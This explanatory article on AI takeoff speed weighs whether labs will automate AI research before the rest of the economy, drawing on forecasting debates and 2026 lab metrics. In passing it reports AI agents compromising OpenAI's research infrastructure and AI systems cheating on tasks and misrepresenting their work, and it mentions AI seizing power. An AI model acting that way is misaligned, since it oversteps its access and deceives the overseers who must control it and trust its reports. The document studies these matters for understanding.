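# Fast and discontinuous AI takeoff when AI research is automated before the rest of the economy

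## What fast, discontinuous and automated mean here

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it better than people can. Cognitive work is roughly anything a person could do from a desk, such as programming, bookkeeping, drafting contracts or designing experiments. Writers on the future of AI have argued since at least 2008 about how long a takeoff would last and how much warning there would be.

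Whether AI takeoff is fast or discontinuous depends a good deal on the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as laboratories, could use them to do AI research (all the work of developing AI systems, including engineering) while lawyers, accountants and civil servants worked much as before. Better AI would then help build better AI, and a laboratory might make a lot of progress before many people outside noticed a difference. Whether that would make takeoff fast, discontinuous or both depends partly on facts nobody knows yet and partly on what the words mean. Using them loosely has caused a fair share of the disagreement.

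### Speed and continuity

A fast takeoff is short in calendar time. A discontinuous takeoff contains a jump, whose size can be measured in years of progress at the earlier pace. If a system appears this March that the earlier trend would have produced five years later, the jump is five years. A takeoff can have either property without the other.

| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Each month's system is a little better than the last, the improvements come quicker and quicker, and AI goes from a fifth of cognitive work to all of it within a year. | AI does little of value until a new training method produces, in one week, a system that outdoes people at everything. |
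| **Slow** | AI takes over one task after another across forty years, much as machinery did on farms. | AI takes over tasks across forty years, except that in year ten a single system brings eight years of progress overnight. The old pace then resumes. |

There is no agreed limit on how long a fast takeoff can last. According to AI Impacts, a research group that works on AI forecasting, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* says he measures from human-level AI to superintelligent AI. An eighteen-month takeoff would be moderate on that scale, though a legislature might have time to pass only one bill before it ended. Much of the later debate is about takeoffs of roughly that length, which many people now call fast.

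"Slow" has caused more confusion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, popularised "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* is by someone who long assumed the phrase meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time. Its author now weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner, because the AI at each stage is already helping to build the next.

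Whether progress is continuous also depends on what one measures. In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the example of a nuclear pile. If the average number of further fissions that each fission triggers rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the reaction goes from dying away to growing exponentially, although the pile itself has barely changed. The claim that AI progress will be continuous is therefore incomplete unless one specifies which quantity will be continuous, such as the ability of the best system, the share of work that AI does, or the size of the world economy.

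### Two ways to time a takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At the roughly 3% Christiano took as normal, doubling takes more than two decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would include the fastest sustained growth in the history of the world economy. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise, any takeoff in which output doubled in a year would count as slow, because the four years ending with that year would also contain a doubling.

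An AI system adds to world output only when somebody uses it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* bases an objection to Christiano's test on this. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years while it is too small to notice, and then overwhelm the rest shortly before the technology becomes transformative. The takeoff would then fail Christiano's test even though the technology had progressed gradually.

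A reply in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the arithmetic of how much this matters. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, AI went from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which, with a little human growth, also doubled the total. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. The preceding four years added little more than that eighth, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though it contains no jump. The dividing line is AI output growing roughly threefold a year.

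Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a different measure in a report that the blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* dates to January 2023. He measured the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily perform 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2022. A capable system that sits unused on a laboratory's servers therefore counts under Davidson's measure but not under Christiano's.

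The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves around the human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. In plainer words, the distinction is between ability, what AI systems could do if somebody set them to work, and use, the work they actually do. Strictly, AI has automated a task only when it does the task, not when it merely could. Davidson thought the gap between ability and use might be large. He guessed that ability would take about three years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, and that use would take about ten to go from 20% to more than 95%, assuming the systems do what their developers intend.

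Davidson's odds also depend heavily on which tasks are counted. Conditional on AI that can do all cognitive tasks arriving by 2100, he put about 25% on a takeoff of under a year and about 50% on one of under three years. When he timed the start and end of takeoff by AI research tasks alone, those figures dropped to about 10% and 30%, although the future he imagined was the same. He expected AI to take on research work earlier than other work, so by the time it could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research and speeding up its own development. Timing takeoff by the whole economy therefore starts the clock late, when progress is already fast. Davidson described the probabilities as still in flux, and they are more useful for this comparison than as forecasts.

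The two measures differ most when a laboratory keeps its best systems for its own research. Those systems could become able to do 100% of cognitive tasks, which ends the takeoff by Davidson's measure, in a year when world output grew by its usual few percent. If the laboratory then released them all, output might double within a year without first having doubled over a four-year period. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, however long the systems' abilities had taken to build up.

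### The debate of 2021

The disagreement over takeoff predates both measures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did, through many people's inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, driven by an AI that could improve itself. Christiano later took up the gradualist side, but expected the change to take years rather than decades.

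*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* records that Christiano and Yudkowsky met on a Discord server on 14 September 2021, and it summarizes their positions. Christiano thought AI would become more useful in each field gradually. Programmers would get "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and these would speed up coding a great deal before anything drastic happened. At some point AI's output in a field would match that of people, and one could then ask how long AI takes to become twice as impactful. He thought this doubling would take about a year, while Yudkowsky's view seemed to him to require it to take weeks.

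Christiano's scenario still ends in an acceleration. His milestone was AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, counting all practical bottlenecks. The next doubling of the pace might take another six months and the one after that three. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about the period before this acceleration. He pictured a world that already "feels crazy", with hundreds of billions of dollars going into automating AI research, the prices of chip-making inputs bid up wildly, and AI revenues probably in the trillions.

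Yudkowsky expected almost none of this to show up in economic growth. Christiano's essay had described the fast scenario as growth jumping from 3% to 3,000% a year without passing through 30%, but Yudkowsky rejected that description too. He thought growth would most likely stay at 5% a year until everybody falls over dead, without ever reaching 3,000%.

He argued for this on two grounds, technology and institutions. On technology, he held that a precursor with 95% of the ingredients need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, share nearly all of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. On institutions, he thought that modern economies reject improvements that depend on a small amount of cleverness. Designing a vaccine can take a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs vaccines in an hour changes very little.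 Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment all leave room for improvement, and that some jurisdictions might refuse to build things but the whole world probably would not.

The chimpanzee argument is about AI's ability, and it works only if AI is missing some ingredient that makes intelligence general. That is hard to check in advance, and Christiano could reasonably reply that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. The vaccine argument is about how AI is used, and it doesn't depend on a missing ingredient. Even if AI's ability rose as smoothly as Christiano expects, the world economy would not reflect it if firms and regulators moved slowly enough.

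Christiano allowed something close to this during the debate. He thought a hard (abrupt) takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI to accelerate AI progress, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then later become willing. Unused ability would build up and take effect all at once. In his scenario, people hold back from using AI in AI research. A laboratory that automates its research first does the reverse, using AI heavily inside while it is mostly absent outside, but the jump happens in the same way. Christiano wasn't certain that takeoff would be gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

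### The exchange of April 2024

The distinction between automating AI research and automating everything became clearer in a short conversation on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. In April 2024 Erik Jenner, a doctoral student in AI safety, posted *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*. He had become more confident in a "slow" takeoff, by which he meant a "pretty continuous" one. It seemed increasingly clear to him that AI systems would do a lot of useful work before they could take over the world, that is, seize power from people against their will. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, a post inspired by Jenner's, reports a similar move from the view common around MIRI in 2018 towards a slower takeoff, along with a move towards expecting advanced AI sooner.

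When a commenter asked how much useful work he had in mind, Jenner said he was roughly imagining AI that automates most of what a remote human expert could do within a few days. He could picture it making much machine-learning research ten or more times faster, but perhaps only doubling the speed of research that involves a lot of thinking and little coding. He was "quite a bit more scared" of AI that could work alone on tasks that take people several months.

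The commenter agreed that AI will be able to do few-day tasks before it can do months-long ones. But he predicted that by the time AI is actually doing most few-day tasks, it will already be able to do months-long ones, and he thought it would also be able to take over the world. He expected this delay because putting AI to work takes time and tedious effort, and would require laboratories to be more open and deploy more aggressively to outside customers than he expected.

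As an invented example, suppose AI becomes able to do few-day tasks in year zero and months-long tasks in year two, and firms need three years to reorganise around any new ability. AI then does most few-day work only in year three, a year after it became able to do months-long tasks. The useful few-day work was supposed to come first and give everybody practice and warning, but it comes second. The argument requires the delay in use to be longer than the interval between the two abilities, but it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. If firms needed only one year, AI would be doing most few-day work before it could do months-long tasks, as Jenner had supposed.

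Jenner replied that he should distinguish more carefully between automating AI research within laboratories and automating the entire economy. He thought laboratories had both the means and the motive to automate AI research, and that this was much more likely to happen than "a bunch of random unrelated things" all being automated. He agreed that if only AI research were automated, takeoff would be "pretty discontinuous in many ways".

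This is a real but limited concession. Jenner did not retract the claim that the ability of AI systems would rise continuously, but he accepted that this rise can appear as a jump to the rest of the world if a laboratory uses the systems internally and few others use them at all. He added the reservation that some of what people expect from a fast or slow takeoff seemed to him to depend more on AI research, or on AI safety research, than on the economy as a whole.

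Jenner's "slow" takeoff could still be fast. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he started from AI that can correctly fix most reported software problems, including ones that would take a developer a few days. He gave a 25% chance that nearly everything economically important would be automated within six months of that point, and a 50% chance that it would be within two years. He said he had made these numbers up on the spot, so they deserve little weight. But by these numbers, his "slow" takeoff is about as likely to fall in the fast and continuous cell of the table as anywhere else. In April 2024 he became less confident that takeoff would be continuous, but only for the case where AI automates research while people still do most other work.

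## Why AI research could be automated before other work

Jenner's April 2024 concession matters only if laboratories automate AI research well before most other work. He thought they would, though he admitted he was making up much of the argument on the spot. Davidson had expected the same order in 2023. His conservative guess was that by the time AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and made that research about 1.3 times faster. His somewhat aggressive guess was 40% and about 1.8 times faster. He gave about a 15% chance that the effect would be smaller than the conservative guess and about a 30% chance that it would be larger than the aggressive one.

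By September 2026, the same expectation had appeared in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with twenty-two authors, including Davidson. They write that companies may well automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a major edge over competitors, and AI companies have unmatched knowledge of their own workflows and data on them. Jenner's reasons overlap with these, and he added that no outside customer or licensing body has to agree. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI or Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research, so they know the work well but also have a stake in how people see it.

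These reasons must explain why AI research would be automated before other work, such as bookkeeping, and not only why AI would become good at research.

### Digital work that comes with a score

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try. They design experiments, which includes writing code and collecting data. They run the experiments, often on many machines at once, while watching for failures. Then they analyse the results. A person can do all of this from a desk, so automating it doesn't require capable robots, which automating nursing or plumbing probably would.

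The fact that AI research is digital explains why AI might take it over before nursing, but not before bookkeeping or tax advice, which are also desk work. Automated research would also still take time, because training one of the most capable models can take three months or more, and an AI doing the research has to wait for the result just as a person does.

Automatic scoring is a better reason. If somebody changes the code that trains a model, a computer can often measure whether training runs faster or whether the trained model makes fewer mistakes. An AI system can therefore try many changes and keep the ones that help, without a person judging each one. Developers can also train a model on these scores, so that it learns from whether its own attempts succeed. AI labs have recently made much of their progress in mathematics and coding this way. In biology, by contrast, Chan and colleagues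 think progress might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

Mistakes also do little damage in much of AI research. A laboratory can try a hundred ideas and discard ninety-nine, losing only some computing time, whereas an accountant who got ninety-nine tax returns wrong would do much more harm. An AI system that occasionally had excellent ideas but often made errors could therefore be useful in research before anybody would trust it with accounting. Davidson expected AI to do relatively well at tasks where a poor answer does limited damage, and at those where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

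AI has progressed quickly on research tasks with clear scoring. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's published results by rerunning the analysis with the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They caution that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

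A score is much less help with deciding what to work on. It can show that a change helped in a small experiment, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the scale of the largest models. It also can't show that the question was worth asking. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so a good score might not reflect a good result. There is some evidence that AI can learn to judge ideas too, since in limited cases AI systems have beaten human experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. But in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a snapshot of how the company's researchers use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer), high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write. Automatic scoring is therefore a good reason to expect early automation of building and running experiments,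 but a weaker reason to expect it for choosing them.

### Permission, knowledge and motive

Jenner's point about permission concerns the use of AI rather than its ability. A laboratory can use its AI systems for its own research without persuading any customer, and AI research, unlike medicine, requires no licence. Even if AI were equally good at both, laboratories would probably use it for research before doctors used it for medicine. Davidson likewise thought the lag between ability and use would be much shorter in AI research than in the wider economy.

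The events of 2026 complicate this a little, because laboratories can restrict their own research. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. On 7 August, it added further restrictions for Astra, then its most capable model, because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI's researchers could move their work to other models without anyone's permission, and the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

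Government intervention could also weaken the argument that laboratories can automate their own research without outside permission. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test AI systems before a company uses them internally. A laboratory would then have to satisfy an outside body, though probably only one, rather than thousands of customers.

AI laboratories also understand their own work better than that of other industries. To automate an insurer's claims department, a laboratory first has to learn how the department operates and obtain its records. For AI research, it already has the history of its own code, including corrections. When an AI system does research badly, the people who notice can talk to the people who train it.

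Jenner noticed that this advantage extends to anything else a laboratory does for itself. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a workforce study in which Anthropic found that its lawyers were processing more contracts, its accounts staff were handling more invoices and its salespeople were closing more deals. The first work to be automated might therefore be all the office work inside AI laboratories, with research as the largest part.

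Jenner argues that training runs keep getting more expensive while the "schlep", the tedious effort of putting AI to use, stays roughly constant, so at some point even a modest improvement in training makes it worth automating AI research. As an invented example, suppose that setting up automated research costs $50 million and leads to improvements that make training 10% cheaper. This would save only $10 million on a $100 million training run, too little to justify the setup, but $500 million on a $5 billion run.

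The high wages of AI researchers give laboratories another motive to automate their work first. If the first AI systems able to replace office workers are expensive to run, it makes sense to use them where wages are highest. Competition is a further motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Laboratories might still prefer to use their chips to earn revenue.

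Most of what makes AI research easy to automate is also true of programming in general, and programmers outside the AI laboratories already use AI tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily. So AI will probably become able to do AI research and other software work at about the same time. The case that AI research will be automated first is stronger when it is about where AI is used rather than what AI is able to do, and when it compares AI research with work that has no automatic score or that AI laboratories do not control.

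### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the reverse order in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They argue that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research and development (R&D). They accept that a technology that automated all R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they deny that R&D would be the most valuable use of AI.

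The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity is the part of output that economists cannot attribute to more labour or equipment, and it grew by about 0.8% a year. Public R&D added perhaps another 0.2 points. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year over the same period, so private and public R&D together account for roughly a fifth of that growth. Around half came from giving each worker more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how between firms.

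Erdil and Barnett also argue that increasing labour raises output more than increasing R&D by the same percentage. In the United States, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D does. The effect of R&D is only about half that of labour even in estimates by economists who assume that R&D drives all growth in total factor productivity, an assumption they call unsupported. The country also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating whatever the economy currently pays the most for would create the most economic value.

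They also assume that a company captures only part of the value of its research, because other firms learn from the results. The company therefore has less reason to use AI systems for R&D than the total benefit to society would justify.

The claim most relevant to the order of automation is that a researcher's job requires much more than reasoning. Erdil and Barnett took fourteen tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, an American survey of occupations, and judged which of them needed only linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. Six did, including writing articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks did. They then had an AI model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of twelve research occupations by whether each needed only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. It classified much of the work as needing more than abstract reasoning.

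They argue that to do all of a researcher's job, AI would need agency (pursuing a goal through many steps without direction), long-context coherence (keeping track of a large project over a long time) and multimodality (working with images and screens as well as text). An AI system with all of these could also do most other jobs, so by the time AI can replace researchers completely, it should already have replaced many people in more routine work.

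They also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up AI progress much, because research requires both ideas and computing power for experiments. As evidence, they point out that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of discoveries.

Even if the productivity figures are all correct, they don't settle which work will be automated first, because laboratories don't choose where to use their systems based on what has driven American productivity since 1988. They can automate AI research first even if automating everything else would do more for the economy, and even if most of AI's eventual value comes from elsewhere. In a reply to readers, one of the two authors restated the thesis as the claim that automating R&D alone would raise output by significantly less than broadly automating other labour.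 That claim is compatible with laboratories automating their own research first.

The premise about who benefits is also weaker for AI than for R&D in general. A laboratory that finds a better way to train models can keep the method secret and use it in its next model. Competitors may catch up later, but Chan and colleagues still expect the laboratory to gain a major competitive edge.

The argument about breadth is harder to answer, but medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers. Their most important task in the survey is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials, and their other tasks include preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. AI researchers do none of these things. But running an AI project for months still takes a lot of agency and long-context coherence, so Erdil and Barnett are probably right that an AI system able to do the whole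 job could learn to do a lot of other office work.

But a laboratory can automate much of its research with AI that can't fully replace any researcher, for example by having AI build and run the experiments that people choose. And even if AI could do most office jobs by then, other firms might not have started using it for them. Erdil and Barnett's argument is strongest against the idea that AI will be able to do everything in research and little else, but it doesn't show that the rest of the economy will adopt AI as early as the laboratories do.

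Critics of the essay made several further arguments for research coming early:

- Research rewards extra intelligence more than most jobs do. A somewhat cleverer researcher might be vastly more productive than her colleagues, so AI that reasons slightly better than people could transform research while it is still clumsy at other office work.
- When earlier tools automated part of research, people still did the rest, and people can keep only a few things in mind and take decades to train. The modest effects of those tools may say little about what happens once people are no longer the limit.
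- Coding assistants had become good only recently when the essay appeared, and many organisations had barely begun to use them.
- Competition between countries may push governments to automate research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons first, because these add more to national power than a general rise in output would.

One critic also argued that a researcher who spends a year automating one narrow task could instead spend it creating a hundred thousand artificial researchers, who could then automate a hundred thousand tasks. This argument is persuasive only if artificial researchers could be built soon. If they are twenty years away, automating the narrow task is the better use of the year.

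### How much AI research AI was doing by late 2026

The most quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it needs to sell shares to the public. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic states in the prospectus that Claude, its AI system, wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September.

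Infobae also lists the weaknesses of the figure. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, or make clear how much of Claude's code is used without a person revising it. Anthropic admits that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, and the 90% comes from the same kind of internal records. The figure also serves as advertising for Claude Code, the programming agent Anthropic sells.

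The prospectus also reports that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024. Nobody claims that AI progress has sped up as much, which would mean Anthropic making a year's progress in about eight days. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and writing code is only part of the work. If an engineer used to spend half her time on it and now spends none, she can get at most twice as much done. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the slow step at Anthropic.

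Since April 2026, Anthropic's monthly internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding payment in shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This shows that Anthropic uses Claude heavily, but customer prices don't show what that use costs the company or how much it benefits.

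A more ambitious measure is the share of research work that Claude "leads". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale that Epoch AI developed and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it without any person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

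Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. These figures cover research as well as programming, so they are more relevant than the share of code written by AI. However, Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so it may undercount work that leaves little written record, such as dropping a bad idea in conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

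The rise from 1% to 26% in six months also doesn't necessarily mean that Claude's ability jumped. If many tasks needed close direction in February and slightly less each month after that, they could all cross the line between AL3 and AL4 in the same summer. The index would then rise sharply even though the improvement was gradual.

Anthropic's workforce study found that the company's agents began working more hours than its employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the reported hours include this waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked. Setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

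OpenAI published comparable figures in September 2026. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

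The intern still needs a lot of help. Between January and July, a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that agents completed successfully. Even this figure may overstate the agents' abilities, since another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures do. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

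There is less evidence about Google. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. That code includes search, maps and email as well as AI, so the figure doesn't specifically measure the automation of AI research. It also doesn't show whether engineers are accepting suggested lines or having AI write whole programs.

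All of these are companies' accounts of themselves, and benchmarks are only a partial check on them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering rather than other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

It is uncertain how soon AI will manage longer projects with less help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a system can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In 2026 it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. Chan and colleagues note that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and report tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Three months of full-time work is about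 500 hours, or five doublings from 16. Even if each doubling took five months, AI would reach that length in a little over two years. But METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and OpenAI's agents often needed help with tasks that take a person less than a day.

None of this shows how much faster AI research is going. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress through more productive staff would take a productivity boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the estimate. Ten times a fourfold boost would be fortyfold, and if this meant that all employees worked forty times faster, the post's author would expect far more than a doubling. He guesses that about fivefold would be enough, and believes that a model from the AI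 Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at around eightfold.

How close Anthropic is to doubling its pace therefore depends on what "four times more productive" means. It could be almost there if staff do everything four times faster, but a long way off if they produce four times as much only of the things that AI makes easy.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies track how their researchers spend their time and how much of their research spending goes to people and how much to machines, because tests of AI's ability may not reflect what it does at work.

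In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it a high level of access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

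## Why other work could lag

If laboratories automate AI research, most other work could still go on much as before, either because people don't use AI for it or because AI can't do it. The difference matters for takeoff because people can suddenly start using ability that has built up unused, but not ability that AI lacks.

Suppose that in 2027 AI becomes able to settle household insurance claims as well as people do, but the regulator forbids it until 2030. When the ban ends, insurers can buy systems that have been ready for three years and have kept improving, so AI might settle most claims within months. Suppose instead that the regulator allows it from 2027, but AI still can't tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one in 2030. Claims handling will then change only once AI learns to spot fraud, and the change will probably be no faster than AI's progress at that task.

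If people still settle insurance claims in 2028, AI may be unable to do the work, or it may be able to but not be used for it. Low use of AI therefore doesn't show whether it has a lot of unused ability or none.

Many jobs fall between these cases. If AI could do everything in claims handling except spot fraud, insurers might not trust it with any of the work. Once it could spot fraud too, they could hand over all the work at once, so a small gain in ability could cause a large increase in use.

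### Work that AI could do but doesn't

A profession can adopt AI widely without getting much more done. In Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), a survey of more than 700 lawyers, 83% used AI at work, but efficiency gains were modest.

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a supply contract: four drafting it, three checking it against the client's other obligations, and three negotiating with the other side. If AI writes the draft in minutes, the client may still not get the contract much sooner or more cheaply.

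One obstacle is licensing. In most of the United States, only a licensed lawyer may advise clients on the law for a fee, so clients can't buy that advice from an AI company. However good the AI is, the number of contracts completed still depends on how many a lawyer can handle.

Liability reduces the time a lawyer saves by using AI. If a clause is wrong, the client will probably sue her rather than the AI's developer, so she reads every line. If checking a draft she didn't write takes five hours instead of three, she has saved two hours out of ten. Axiom, a legal services company, says legal teams that haven't adopted AI are waiting for clearer rules rather than a better business case. Axiom sells to such teams, so this is weak evidence, but liability would give them a good reason to wait.

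The AI also needs the client's old contracts, its prices and a record of which terms the client has refused. These may be scattered across emails and several incompatible databases. Company treasuries, which manage a firm's cash and borrowing, have the same difficulty. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Treasuries Are Slow to Adopt AI, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of treasury teams used AI for core work such as financial forecasting, largely because they lacked expertise and their data were messy.

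Then the law firm has to reorganise. If it bills by the hour, saving two hours on a ten-hour job means charging for only eight. To profit from AI, it has to change its prices. It also has to find another way to train junior lawyers, who used to learn by drafting. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), corporate clients want their outside firms to use AI, but little pushes the two sides to work together on it, so neither knows the other's goals.

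Finally, work may need physical things that AI doesn't supply. These matter much more in manufacturing than for a supply contract. A better design for a pump is worth little until a factory has the tools to make it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption lagged in manufacturing, retail and wholesale, and that firms were least likely to use AI for distribution, production and sourcing. This doesn't show that the need for physical things caused the lag. A warehouse may use little AI because its managers are slow to adopt it or because no AI can stack its shelves.

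Some of these obstacles could be removed faster than others. A change in licensing rules can take effect for a whole profession in one day. Connecting AI to a firm's records can take months, although AI that is good at programming could do part of the job. Reorganising an old firm can take years, but a new firm that uses AI from the start doesn't need to reorganise and might take the old firm's customers. A factory takes years to build even when the design is excellent. AI's unused ability to give legal advice could therefore have large effects soon after a rule changed, while its unused ability to design pumps would take longer to matter.

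AI may also be able to do a job but cost too much to use. Erdil expects automating all remote work to take about twenty years. He thinks AI will at first need at least as much computing power for this work as the brains of the people who do it now. He points out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks that involve many steps, such as researching a question online.

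*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in McKinsey's annual survey, operating costs had constrained the use of AI at about 20% of respondents' organisations. Where cost is the obstacle, AI use is less likely to jump suddenly, because prices usually fall gradually and the world's chips limit how much AI people can use at once.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

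AI may also improve at AI research without improving much at other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow capabilities, which help improve AI's algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help produce the goods and services people pay for.

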